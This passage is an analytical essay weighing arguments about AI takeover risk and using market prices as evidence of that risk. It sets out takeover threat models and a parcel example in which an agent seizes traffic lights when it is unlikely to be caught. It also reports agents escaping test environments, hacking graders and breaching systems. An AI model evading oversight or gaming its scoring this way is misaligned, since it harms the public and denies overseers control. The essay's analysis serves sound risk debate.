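Ball starts by distinguishing intelligence from knowledge. He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, so a smarter mind finds better patterns or finds them sooner. Aristotle was surely cleverer than Ball, but Ball would beat him in a biology exam. He argues that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would not invent all of modern science within a few decades, because only so much can be worked out from first principles. Ball is responding to Yudkowsky, who, by Ball's account, thinks a superintelligence could work out the theory of relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple.

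People mostly gain knowledge by observing and testing, and Ball argues that thinking can't always speed this up. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its outcome in fewer steps than the process itself takes. His standard examples are grids of black and white cells in which a simple rule determines each row from the row above. The only way to learn the millionth row seems to be to work out the 999,999 before it. Ball's example is a dry planet with mountains that is about to acquire an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligence with a perfect map could guess roughly where water would collect, but Ball thinks it could not work out exactly where every river and lake would be in 50 years any faster than nature would form them. Living cells, ecosystems and economies are complex systems too, so anyone who wants to change them precisely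 has to run experiments, which take time and money.

Ball adds that some knowledge is secret and some exists only in groups of people, as at TSMC. An AI trying to take over would therefore have to obtain capital, deal with systems that nobody can predict, learn facts that other people are hiding, and get past every procedure that requires human approval. His confidence comes from the combination of these obstacles. He still expects malicious users of AI to do serious and perhaps catastrophic harm, and he says he would support a ban if an AI could master molecular nanotechnology overnight.

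### Hayek's knowledge problem

Ball describes his point about scattered knowledge as a restatement of Hayek's. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how a society should decide what to do with its resources. If one mind knew all the facts about people's wants and the available materials and skills, the answer would be a matter of logic. But no mind ever has all these facts, which exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" spread among everyone in the society.

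Hayek accepted that a panel of experts could command the best scientific knowledge, but he cared more about knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone else knows of an idle machine or a worker whose skills the firm is wasting. Such facts go out of date quickly, and a central office cannot collect them as statistics because statistics lump together things that differ in the ways that matter. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

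That person still needs some information about the rest of the world, and prices provide it. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises when a source disappears or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, and thousands of manufacturers then use less of it or switch to substitutes. They don't need to know why tin has become scarce, and hardly any of them do.

An AI that had read every scientific paper would have only the part of human knowledge that Hayek was willing to leave to experts. It would still lack local knowledge, such as which steamer was half empty. This is a good argument against letting one AI plan an economy, but a weaker argument that no AI could seize power over one. Hayek claimed that central planners waste resources, but a wasteful government can last a long time. The Soviet Union ran a centrally planned economy badly for about sixty years, and its rulers stayed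 in power for nearly all of that time.

The tin example also counts against Ball's argument. If manufacturers can use tin without knowing anything about mines, an AI with money could, like Apple, use chips without knowing how TSMC makes them. But it would then depend on TSMC's staff, who could stop selling once they realised who the customer was. An AI can also run many copies of itself. A copy in every warehouse and office could observe local conditions directly, much like Hayek's shipper, but the copies would still have to pass on what they learned to one another, and nobody knows how well they would do it.

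### What a takeover would actually require

A commenter on Ball's essay objects that taking over the world doesn't require predicting rivers 50 years ahead. Dictators and generals can't predict complex systems either, and some have conquered large parts of the world. The commenter thinks Ball should ask instead whether AI will be able to do every economically important job, including very hard ones such as building the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, which people already do without superhuman foresight. The commenter concedes that a takeover looks unlikely until AI can do all of this work, largely because the AI could not sustain itself afterwards without people.

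In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, Alon (2026) answers each of Ball's obstacles. AI agents have already acquired cryptocurrency, at least once without being instructed to, which suggests that capital is not much of a barrier. An AI would not need to predict complex systems perfectly as long as it handled them better than people do. Hackers, blackmailers and spies often obtain hidden knowledge, and many employees now voluntarily paste confidential material into chatbots. Human oversight works only if people notice that something is wrong, and an AI could be working on thousands of them at once.

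The reply about secrets is weaker than it looks. Alon cites the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, who passed on detailed plans of the atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years and an enormous industrial effort to test its own bomb. The stolen plans spared Soviet scientists a great deal of research but did much less to reduce the work of building the bomb.

Ball relies on the combination of obstacles, so it matters whether they are independent. If an AI has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of the four, and success with one does not help with the next, it will get past all four about 6 per cent of the time. But success with one may help with others, since money can buy secrets and officials. If getting past the first obstacle gives the AI an 80 per cent chance at each of the others, its chance of getting past all four rises to about 26 per cent. These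 figures are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real ones.

Alon also calculates that ten thousand copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do about 274 years of thinking in a single day. How frightening that is depends on how much of the work is thinking. If a new biological weapon would take human scientists ten years to develop, with two spent thinking and eight spent growing cultures, building equipment and waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking would shorten the project only to eight years. But a better scientist also chooses better experiments. If the AI needed only a quarter as many, the eight years would shrink to two, and running some experiments at the same time would shorten the project further. Ball has campaigned for automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel. These might help medicine as much as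 he hopes, but they would also weaken one of the obstacles he is counting on.

The AI results of 2026 do not settle the matter, because the largest gains came in work that a computer can check. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In mathematics and programming, a system can try an idea, use a program to find the mistake, and quickly try another. This work rarely requires slow and expensive experiments, so Ball can accept all of these results without changing his mind. The results are strong evidence against the view that machines can only rearrange what people already know. But they provide little evidence about how quickly AI will improve at growing cells or running a factory, where each attempt may take weeks.

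Computer security is an awkward case for Ball. A hacker often learns within seconds whether an attack has worked, so AI should improve at hacking much as it has at mathematics. Banks, power grids and armies all depend on computers, and an AI that controlled enough of them could pay or threaten people to do the physical work it could not do itself. The agents that escaped their test environments in the summer did far less than this, but they got into other organisations' systems without a laboratory or a factory.

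### Whether a machine can want anything

Even a machine that could take over would be harmless if nothing led it to try. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them for it, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says that AI has no wants or goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He adds that the people who fear it have no testable hypothesis.

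Andreessen is probably right that AI has not inherited the appetites of animals, but a system can pursue a result without being alive. A chess program has no feelings about winning, yet it still takes its opponent's queen, and if the opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. It has a goal in the limited sense that it keeps steering towards the same result when circumstances change. Companies now sell AI agents because they do this. In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the scholar Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor a few pages before insisting that AI is only code. If code can act compassionately without being alive, it can presumably act ruthlessly too.

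Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis was fair, but one prediction, that systems rewarded for high scores would try to tamper with the scoring, came true in the Hugging Face incident. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, concludes that misalignment is already a real problem. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a different lesson from another breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal. Korman argues that the danger is mundane and that the companies make it worse by dwelling on a future machine god. Page and Korman could both be right, since an agent can break into a website without any plan to rule the world, and ordinary security may be the best defence against it. Either way, AI agents pose a security threat that an appliance such as a toaster does not.

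Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of an AI that talks to the user does not seem to control the part that writes the code. He compares the talking part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who apparently wanted good relations with the Soviet Union and learned of the German invasion only hours beforehand. If he is right, a system's politeness in conversation gives little assurance about what it will do as an agent, even though people find it hard to imagine a friendly chatbot doing harm. Yudkowsky formed this view mainly by using two current models, and he thinks the Hugging Face incident fits it, but this is thin evidence for a claim about how the systems work inside.

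Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Similarly, a bank does not need its cashiers to love it as long as they don't steal when they get the chance. An advocate of caution therefore has to argue that AI systems will misbehave when the stakes are high, which is a stronger claim than that they differ from people.

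### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander complained that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous, and challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs more than truth. He gave his arguments in the letter instead. Alexander replied on 6 October, and Pinker published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November.

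Pinker and Alexander first disagree about what intelligence is. Pinker objects to treating it as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that his argument doesn't depend on the idea Pinker rejects. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level.

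Alexander also reviews Pinker's forecasting record. In 2022 both joined a discussion of why GPT-3 could not count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to get this right and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not infer that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. This record damages Pinker's credibility as a forecaster and makes premise 1 harder to deny.

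Pinker has the stronger argument on premise 2, because his remark about observation and experiment is close to Ball's argument, and a list of things chatbots have learned to do does not rebut it. Alexander has further evidence that intelligence is general. Psychologists find that mental abilities are correlated in people, and researchers have found the same in rats and across primate species. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. But a computer can do all three tasks without physically interacting with the world, so the correlation among AI models is weak evidence that skill at them carries over to laboratories and factories.

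In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker wrote that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find the means to an end, and it does not supply the end. He argued that humans have both intelligence and the wish to dominate because of natural selection, and that engineers have no reason to combine the two in a machine. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quote him mocking the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

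Nick Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Pinker infers that a clever AI need not want to dominate people, while Bostrom infers that it need not want to be kind to them. Both inferences are sound, so the dispute is about what goals AI systems will have and what those goals will lead them to do.

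In his September letter Pinker still calls most of the disaster scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. In his 2018 book he objected that such a machine would have to be brilliant enough to conquer the world and too stupid to understand what its owners had meant. This was a good criticism of some early stories. Current models usually understand very well what people mean, but that does not guarantee that they will do it. The agents that tried to hack their grader could presumably have explained that their makers would not approve.

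Pinker also distrusts how his opponents reason. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that they start from a couple of assumptions and then keep adding dubious ones. Cowen, who posted it, called Pinker harsh but said his own view was not far from Pinker's. In November Pinker attacked *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, and this one has many, including the level of the Dow Jones index. But its takeover can't be dismissed as magic, because it relies on politics, factories and germs.

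Pinker calls Alexander's estimates of the risk, which range from one in five to one in three, "moods with decimal points". *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in Rand's voice, awards Pinker a point for the phrase. Pinker is right that there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate the risk, but a government deciding how much restraint to impose will still rely on some estimate, even if unwritten. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated by governments, and that neither wants to ban it.

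### Why almost any goal makes power useful

The usual reply to Pinker on motives is that an AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Money, computing power, information and freedom from interference help with almost any task, so systems with very different goals might all try to get them. Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom later wrote the best-known version. A machine that fetches coffee could resist being switched off without fearing death, because it can't fetch the coffee when it is off.

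Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to deliver 1,000 parcels by Friday. Using the firm's vans, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of success. It could also break into the city's traffic system and turn every light green for its drivers. That plan would succeed 99 per cent of the time if nobody noticed, but if somebody did, they would shut the agent down and the parcels would not arrive. If the chance of getting caught is 20 per cent, the plan works only 79 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.99), and an agent whose only goal is to deliver the parcels will leave the traffic system alone. If a more capable agent with the same goal has only a 1 per cent chance of getting caught, the plan works 98 per cent of the time, and that agent will take over the traffic lights.

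So power can be useful for a task without being worth the risk of seizing it. Pinker can fairly say that most machines with most goals will have easier ways to do their jobs. But the agent in the example behaves well only while people can catch it, so good behaviour under close supervision would be a poor guide to what it will do later. The example also connects the two premises. Even a ruthless system would have little reason to try to seize power if Ball is right that attempts would nearly always fail, but if he is wrong, systems would have more reason to try as they became more capable.

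The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about parcels. Most people who could get away with stealing don't steal, because they care about other things too. Developers try to train similar scruples into their models, but arithmetic can't show whether the training has worked.

Arepo (2026) is more hostile to the idea, arguing in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that its supporters have never defined it clearly enough to make real predictions, and that on the most charitable reading it predicts the behaviour of AI poorly. The parcel example supports part of this complaint, since the outcome depended entirely on the chance of getting caught, which the theory does not specify. The Hugging Face incident gives the theory some support, because the agents sought access to other computers and control over the grader, both of which would help them get a high score. But taking a shortcut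 to a high score is very different from seeking control of the world.

### Deutsch on artificial persons

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, has a more unusual reason for optimism. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a program that can create new explanations of any kind, as people can. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch told an audience that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that progress in AI is not progress towards it. He thinks a program that does what its makers want is the opposite of AGI. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". A system that only turns prompts into output does not do this, however good the output is.

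Deutsch argues that an AI that chose its own motives would be a person, and that shackling its thinking would be slavery. He believes that people improve their moral ideas the same way they improve their scientific ones, by guessing, listening to criticism and dropping what fails. An artificial person could do the same, and so could learn that its first goals were bad, unlike the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, which never questions its goal of making paperclips. In *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, the host summarises Deutsch's position as the belief that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans do.

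If Deutsch is right about what a person is, his argument gives no reason to think that powerful systems that are not people would be safe. On his account, a program could solve hard mathematical problems and break into computers without ever questioning its goals. Such a program would be more like the paperclip maximiser than an open-minded colleague. The behaviour of the agents in 2026 fits that description more easily than it fits that of a moral learner.

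The comparison with humans is also less reassuring than it sounds. People can learn from criticism, but they can also refuse to, as Stalin did when he had his critics shot. Most people listen to others partly because they live among equals who can refuse to cooperate with them. Deutsch has argued that humans could keep up with artificial minds by using the same computers to add to their own speed and memory. They would need to do so in time. Human tyrants depend on soldiers who might disobey, and they eventually die, but an artificial person that could copy itself might have neither limitation.

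## Market prices and bets as a test of the warnings

Nobody can yet check most claims about what a superintelligence could or would do, so some economists look at what people do with their money. They reason that if AI were likely to cause a catastrophe soon, investors could profit from knowing it, and their trades would move prices.

### Why economists treat prices as evidence

In Hayek's example, the price of tin let manufacturers respond to a shortage they knew nothing about. Share and bond prices can also convey information about the future. When an investor learns that a drug has failed its trial and sells the maker's shares, the price falls, and people who have never heard of the trial can see that something is wrong. Investors who are usually mistaken lose money, so they have less influence on later prices. Pundits and survey respondents face no such penalty. The Japan Times (2025)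 applied this argument to AI, reasoning that if investors thought AI might transform the economy, asset prices should reflect it.

Tyler Cowen applies this reasoning to other subjects too. In The Free Press, he suggested using property values to judge whether immigration makes cities better or worse. The method appeals to market liberals because it relies on the judgment of thousands of people with money at stake rather than on a panel of experts.

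### Cowen's challenge

In the 2024 Marginal Revolution post *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, Cowen writes that many people who fear AI, when asked whether they are "short the market", reply that nobody can short the apocalypse. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price has fallen. Cowen answers that the trade need not last until the apocalypse, because conditions would presumably get worse first. People who saw this coming could short some markets, or buy contracts that gain value when prices swing violently, and spend the profits on relieving suffering in Somalia for the few years that remained.

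At a conference in Berkeley, many people who warn of AI catastrophe told Tyler Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise, because an advanced AI would deceive everyone until it was ready. Cowen thinks this weakens their position. If prices will not fall even partly in advance, then no event or further argument will persuade even a few more investors. He asks what these people could know that would not spread over the next twenty years, and why they should believe it themselves.

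In September 2026, Cowen again challenged people worried about AI risk to make forecasts that someone could use to invest, according to *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026).

The challenge works well against anyone who expects a long and visible decline. Cowen's reply to people who expect a surprise is less convincing, because he treats persuading investors as the same thing as persuading anyone. The events of 2026 persuaded many people, including Amodei, but the markets hardly reacted to the danger that worried those people. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), published about two weeks after Coxon's resignation, found that investors worried mainly about overpriced shares and circular financing among AI firms. According to Kotlikoff's *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (2026), the technology-heavy Nasdaq index did not peak until 6 October and had fallen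 8 per cent by 1 November. Anyone who shorted it on the morning after the resignation would still have been losing money four weeks later.

A different warning, published by the firm Citrini Research in February 2026, moved prices in a day. It was an imaginary account of 2028, in which AI pushes unemployment above 10 per cent and sets off a financial crisis. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the Dow Jones index fell 1.7 per cent, but also mentioned tariffs. Cowen called the scenario "incorrect right off the bat", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). So an essay about AI can move the market, as Cowen's challenge assumes, but if he is right about this one, investors also act on bad arguments. During a steep fall in technology shares in July, Krugman's *The Chips Are Down* urged great caution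 about reading meaning into stock-market events.

### The replies, and which ones Cowen has answered

The simplest objection is that money is worthless after extinction. Cowen answers that his trades would pay out before then. Others ask why they should have to gamble, and he says that, given what they believe, they would be hedging. Both objections were on a list of ten that he called "first-order wrong". He left most of the others for readers to refute, and suggested that they ask an AI model for help.

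His point about hedging is only partly right. Homeowners buy fire insurance because they would need money to rebuild after a fire. Money that arrives a few months before extinction is much less useful to someone who wants a comfortable old age, though it might help someone who wants to fund a last attempt at prevention.

Matthew Yglesias, a political writer, has a better reply. The investment advice he gets from people who worry about AI safety is mostly bullish: buy Nvidia, take a job at Anthropic and keep the shares, or buy options that pay if the whole market rises quickly. These people believe AI will transform the economy and has some chance of killing everyone, and the transformation usually matters more to an investor.

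A made-up example shows why. Suppose shares will rise by 50 per cent if AI goes well, and fall by 60 per cent ahead of a catastrophe that people can see coming. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 10 per cent chance expects to gain 39 per cent on average (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 60) and should own shares. The expected return is negative only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 45 per cent. Most of the AI researchers in the survey that Smith cites put the risk far below that, so they can be sincerely frightened and still buy shares.

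Yglesias admits that it is a little embarrassing for people worried about AI to invest exactly as the optimists do. Cowen dismisses the Nvidia reply, and he has a point. A profit on Nvidia shares is evidence for premise 1 (people are likely to build far more capable AI), but it is not evidence either way about whether that AI will be dangerous. Yglesias has, however, answered Cowen's original question of why worried people do not bet against the market.

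An investor who correctly predicts a crash can also lose money by betting on it too early. An investor with $100 in savings shorts $100 worth of an index fund, and the broker holds the savings as security. If the fund doubles during an AI boom, the investor has lost $100, and the broker closes the trade. If the fund then falls by 90 per cent, the investor makes nothing from the fall. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, makes this point by citing Keynes's saying that the market can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent. Expertise offers little protection. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that specialises in AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026, as Cowen himself noted in The Free Press.

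Investors can limit such losses with put options, which give them the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date. Krishnan asks why worried people don't at least keep renewing long-dated puts. If this cost them 2 per cent of their savings a year, ten years of waiting would use up about 18 per cent. That is cheap for someone who is nearly certain of a crash, but expensive for someone who thinks it has a one-in-ten chance. Cowen's list includes the complaint that nobody knows when the world will end, but he has not explained how someone who is right about the danger but wrong about the date should keep the trade going.

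Krishnan initially expected to show that people worried about AI catastrophe could bet on it if they tried. He sketched an "AI Collapse Linked Note" that a bank might write for a customer with a few million dollars. But he eventually conceded that someone who expects a sudden end, at an unknown date and with no visible warning, has no way to bet on it. He complains that such a belief is unfalsifiable. Markets, at least, cannot test it, though experiments on how AI systems behave could still provide evidence for or against it.

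### The interest-rate test

Share prices are a poor test partly because good and bad news about AI push them in opposite directions. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at long-term interest rates, which ought to rise in either case. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, brought the idea to a wider audience in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023).

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now. If many people stop saving and start borrowing, lenders can charge more.

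To put this into symbols, imagine someone deciding whether to spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real rate *r*. Three things reduce what the repayment is worth to them:

- *ρ*, time preference, is the yearly rate at which they discount the future merely because it is later.
- *δ*, the hazard rate, is the chance of catastrophe per year, given survival so far.
- *g* is the yearly growth of their consumption, and *γ* measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Economists call *γ* risk aversion, because a person for whom extra dollars lose value quickly also dislikes gambles.

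The person is indifferent between spending and lending when the repayment, after all three reductions, is worth exactly the dollar they gave up:

(1 + *r*)(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *δ*) / (1 + *g*)ᵞ = 1

When the rates are small, taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

The real interest rate is roughly time preference plus the hazard rate plus risk aversion times growth. This approximation is less accurate when the values are large, but it shows roughly how high a rate investors should demand.

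| What people expect | Time preference | Hazard rate | Risk aversion × growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1% | 0% | 1 × 2% | 3% |
| A 10% chance of extinction every year | 1% | 10% | 1 × 2% | 13% |
| An AI boom | 1% | 0% | 1 × 30% | 31% |
| A 10% chance of extinction over ten years | 1% | about 1% | 1 × 2% | about 4% |

The last row is close to Hubinger's estimate, which Fortune reported. Even a figure that alarming adds only one percentage point when spread over ten years.

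Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In a later academic version, they used surveys of inflation expectations in many countries to estimate real rates, and found that long-term rates are higher where people expect faster growth. This supports the growth part of the formula. The hazard part is harder to test, since bond markets have had few occasions to price a serious chance of extinction.

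Rates have since risen. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold inflation-protected bonds with almost 30 years to run at a real yield of 2.973 per cent. That was the highest yield at such a sale since 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Tipswatch puts the real yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds in July at 2.438 per cent. DoubleLine reported that yields on ordinary 30-year bonds also rose, reaching 5.27 per cent, their highest since 2007.

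Somebody could read these figures as signs of AI, but Tipswatch attributes them mostly to an inflation shock. The AI industry is also borrowing and spending so much that it could raise rates regardless of what anyone believes about the distant future. Clark Center Forum cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will grow from 1.8 per cent of US output in 2026 to 2.8 per cent in 2028. The formula gives a real rate of about 3 per cent for ordinary times. Investors who saw a 50 per cent chance of extinction within the next ten years should demand about 7 percentage points more yield on a ten-year bond.

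Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the formula treats all economic growth alike. If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would be worth less to them. But if AI led to a pill that added ten healthy years to a life, people might save more to afford it, and rates would fall.

The formula also treats everyone as one average person. Workers who expect AI to take their wages while the profits go to others have good reason to save more. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which people differ, and its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than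 20 per cent. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates instead rose well before the technology arrived. Because changing the assumptions can reverse the result, a low interest rate is weaker evidence against an AI boom than it seemed in 2023. The newer result concerns growth, however, so it does less to explain why investors who feared imminent death would keep lending at low rates.

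### Betting on the end of the world

Two people who disagree can also bet directly with each other, but a person who bets on extinction and wins cannot collect. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist and a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason University, solves this problem by paying his opponent up front.

In January 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that did not share human values had ended the world before 1 January 2030. If that happens, Yudkowsky will have had the use of $100 that he never has to repay. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth at the deadline, or if a person who wanted to end the world deliberately used an AI to do it.

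The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since no loan is repaid if the world ends. It differs very little. Doubling money in 13 years takes a real return of about 5.5 per cent a year, and Caplan himself called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. Someone who had no other way to borrow and valued a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030 should have accepted only if they put the chance of extinction above 50 per cent. But anyone who could borrow more cheaply from a bank should have done so, whatever they thought the chance of extinction was.

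Yudkowsky added that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had just lost two large bets, on a Go match and on the 2016 presidential election, while Caplan kept winning, and he hoped to exploit Caplan's winning streak by getting him to bet on the world's survival. The bet is therefore an unreliable guide to how likely Yudkowsky thought the world was to end.

A reader of Caplan's post described an older bet that came closer to the real disagreement. In 2008 the reader paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without human values and the world survives. The bet separates the danger of such an AI from the question of when it will arrive. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average only if the chance that he will have to pay is below 1 per cent.

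In 2026 Caplan found a second taker, Greg Colbourn, and paid him $250 in return for $500 in 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Because the bet has less than four years to run, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at 19 per cent a year or more after inflation. He must either be very pessimistic or care more about making a public point than about the money. The sums are too small to rule out that he mainly wants to make a point, and Caplan says that nobody else had tried to make the bet with him in the nine years between the two.

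Caplan also says he has never met an "AI doomer" who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they would all do if they took their view seriously. That is wrong for someone with Hubinger's estimate, because a 1 per cent yearly chance of never having to repay only makes a 6 per cent loan about as attractive as a 5 per cent one, and few people would ruin their retirement for that. Caplan's argument is fair when applied to people who think extinction is more likely than not by 2030, but even they may prefer to spend their remaining time trying to prevent it, and banks limit what anyone can borrow.

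Prepayment also exposes the optimist to default. If the world survives, Caplan gets paid only if the pessimist still has $500, and a pessimist who followed his advice about borrowing would be a very bad credit risk.

### Risks too small or too distant to show in prices

Market prices reflect an expectation only if traders hold it and can make money from it. If most large investors became convinced that AI would either enrich or kill everyone within ten years, long-term real rates would probably rise far above 3 per cent. Rates have not done so, which is decent evidence that few of these investors believe it. Whether they should believe it depends on what they know. Cowen holds that no one can foresee what AI will bring. If he is right, bond traders cannot foresee it either, and their calm should not reassure anyone much.

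Even if traders were well informed, a moderate risk would barely move bond yields. Take the numbers for ordinary times, and suppose growth stays at 2 per cent for 20 years and then jumps to 30 per cent for ten. A 30-year bond would yield about 12 per cent if everyone were certain of this, about 5 per cent if they gave it a 50 per cent chance, and only 3.3 per cent if they gave it a 10 per cent chance. The yield moves so little because people would value the repayment most if the boom never came, so they would price the bond mainly for that case.

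Extinction risk is just as hard to see in bond yields. A 10 per cent chance of extinction in the next 30 years should add about 0.35 percentage points to the yield on a 30-year bond. Convex Trade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* shows the real yield rising by that much, from 2.43 to 2.78 per cent, between 27 February and 27 March 2026. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* connects the rise with the start of the war between the United States and Iran. A risk that would justify enormous public effort would therefore move yields about as much as one month of war news. Catastrophes expected after the 2050s would barely affect even the longest US government bonds.

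Market prices leave out some losses. A share price cannot fall below zero, so a 5 per cent chance of extinction lowers an AI company's value by at most about 5 per cent, which slightly better sales forecasts would offset. Shareholders have a financial reason to count the money they might lose, but not the lives of people who own no shares or are not yet born, and those people have no way to trade against them.

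## Competition as a safeguard and as a race

According to premise 5, competition will not correct this unaided, because AI companies, like their shareholders, ignore strangers' losses when they decide how fast to develop AI. Market liberals mostly reject that premise. They expect rival AI systems to keep each other in check, doubt that one company could leap far ahead of the rest, and think customers will refuse to pay for an AI they can't trust.

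### Rival systems as checks on one another

Andreessen ends *Why AI Will Save the World* by advising governments to let large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all build AI as fast as they can, and to let nobody use regulation to shut out the others. He and the members of e/acc favour open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) so that anyone can run or alter a copy. They argue that if everyone has powerful AI, people don't have to depend on the good behaviour of just three companies, a bank can use one AI to catch another that is trying to rob it, and a rogue system has to contend with millions of others.

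Competition works as a safeguard only if the rivals are close in strength and attack is not much easier than defence. Suppose a power grid has 1,000 weak points, and a defending AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of closing each one. The chance that at least one stays open is still 63 per cent, and an attacker needs only one. Defenders have advantages too, since they know their own systems and can start looking for weak points first. They may do well in software but badly in biology, where a germ can spread before anyone has a vaccine.

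Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, sketches how people might keep a balance of power among AIs. Everyone would first get a personal AI that fell short of superintelligence. Developers would then repeatedly improve it and give everyone the new version, keeping each improvement small enough that the new version could not defeat all the old ones combined. A developer who withheld a new version would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win. Dickens, who would prefer a pause, gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of dealing with developers who refuse to share, and doubts that it would help if attack is easier than defence. The plan would also require slow progress, monitoring of chips and some way to shut down developers who cheat. It would therefore need much the same treaty and inspectors as a pause, which e/acc's members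 do not want.

In 2026 developers moved away from sharing their best systems. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. In China, Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed, and Zhipu released the weights of its new model in stages after security reviews. Each decision may be wise, but if the AIs available to the public are weaker than the ones inside the laboratories, only a handful of competitors can check the strongest systems.

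Andreessen's own view of software markets is a further difficulty. He told Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that the best software companies win in the long run, and noted that investors valued Tesla above the rest of the world's car industry combined. If AI rewards the best company that heavily, free competition could produce one dominant firm and so end the balance.

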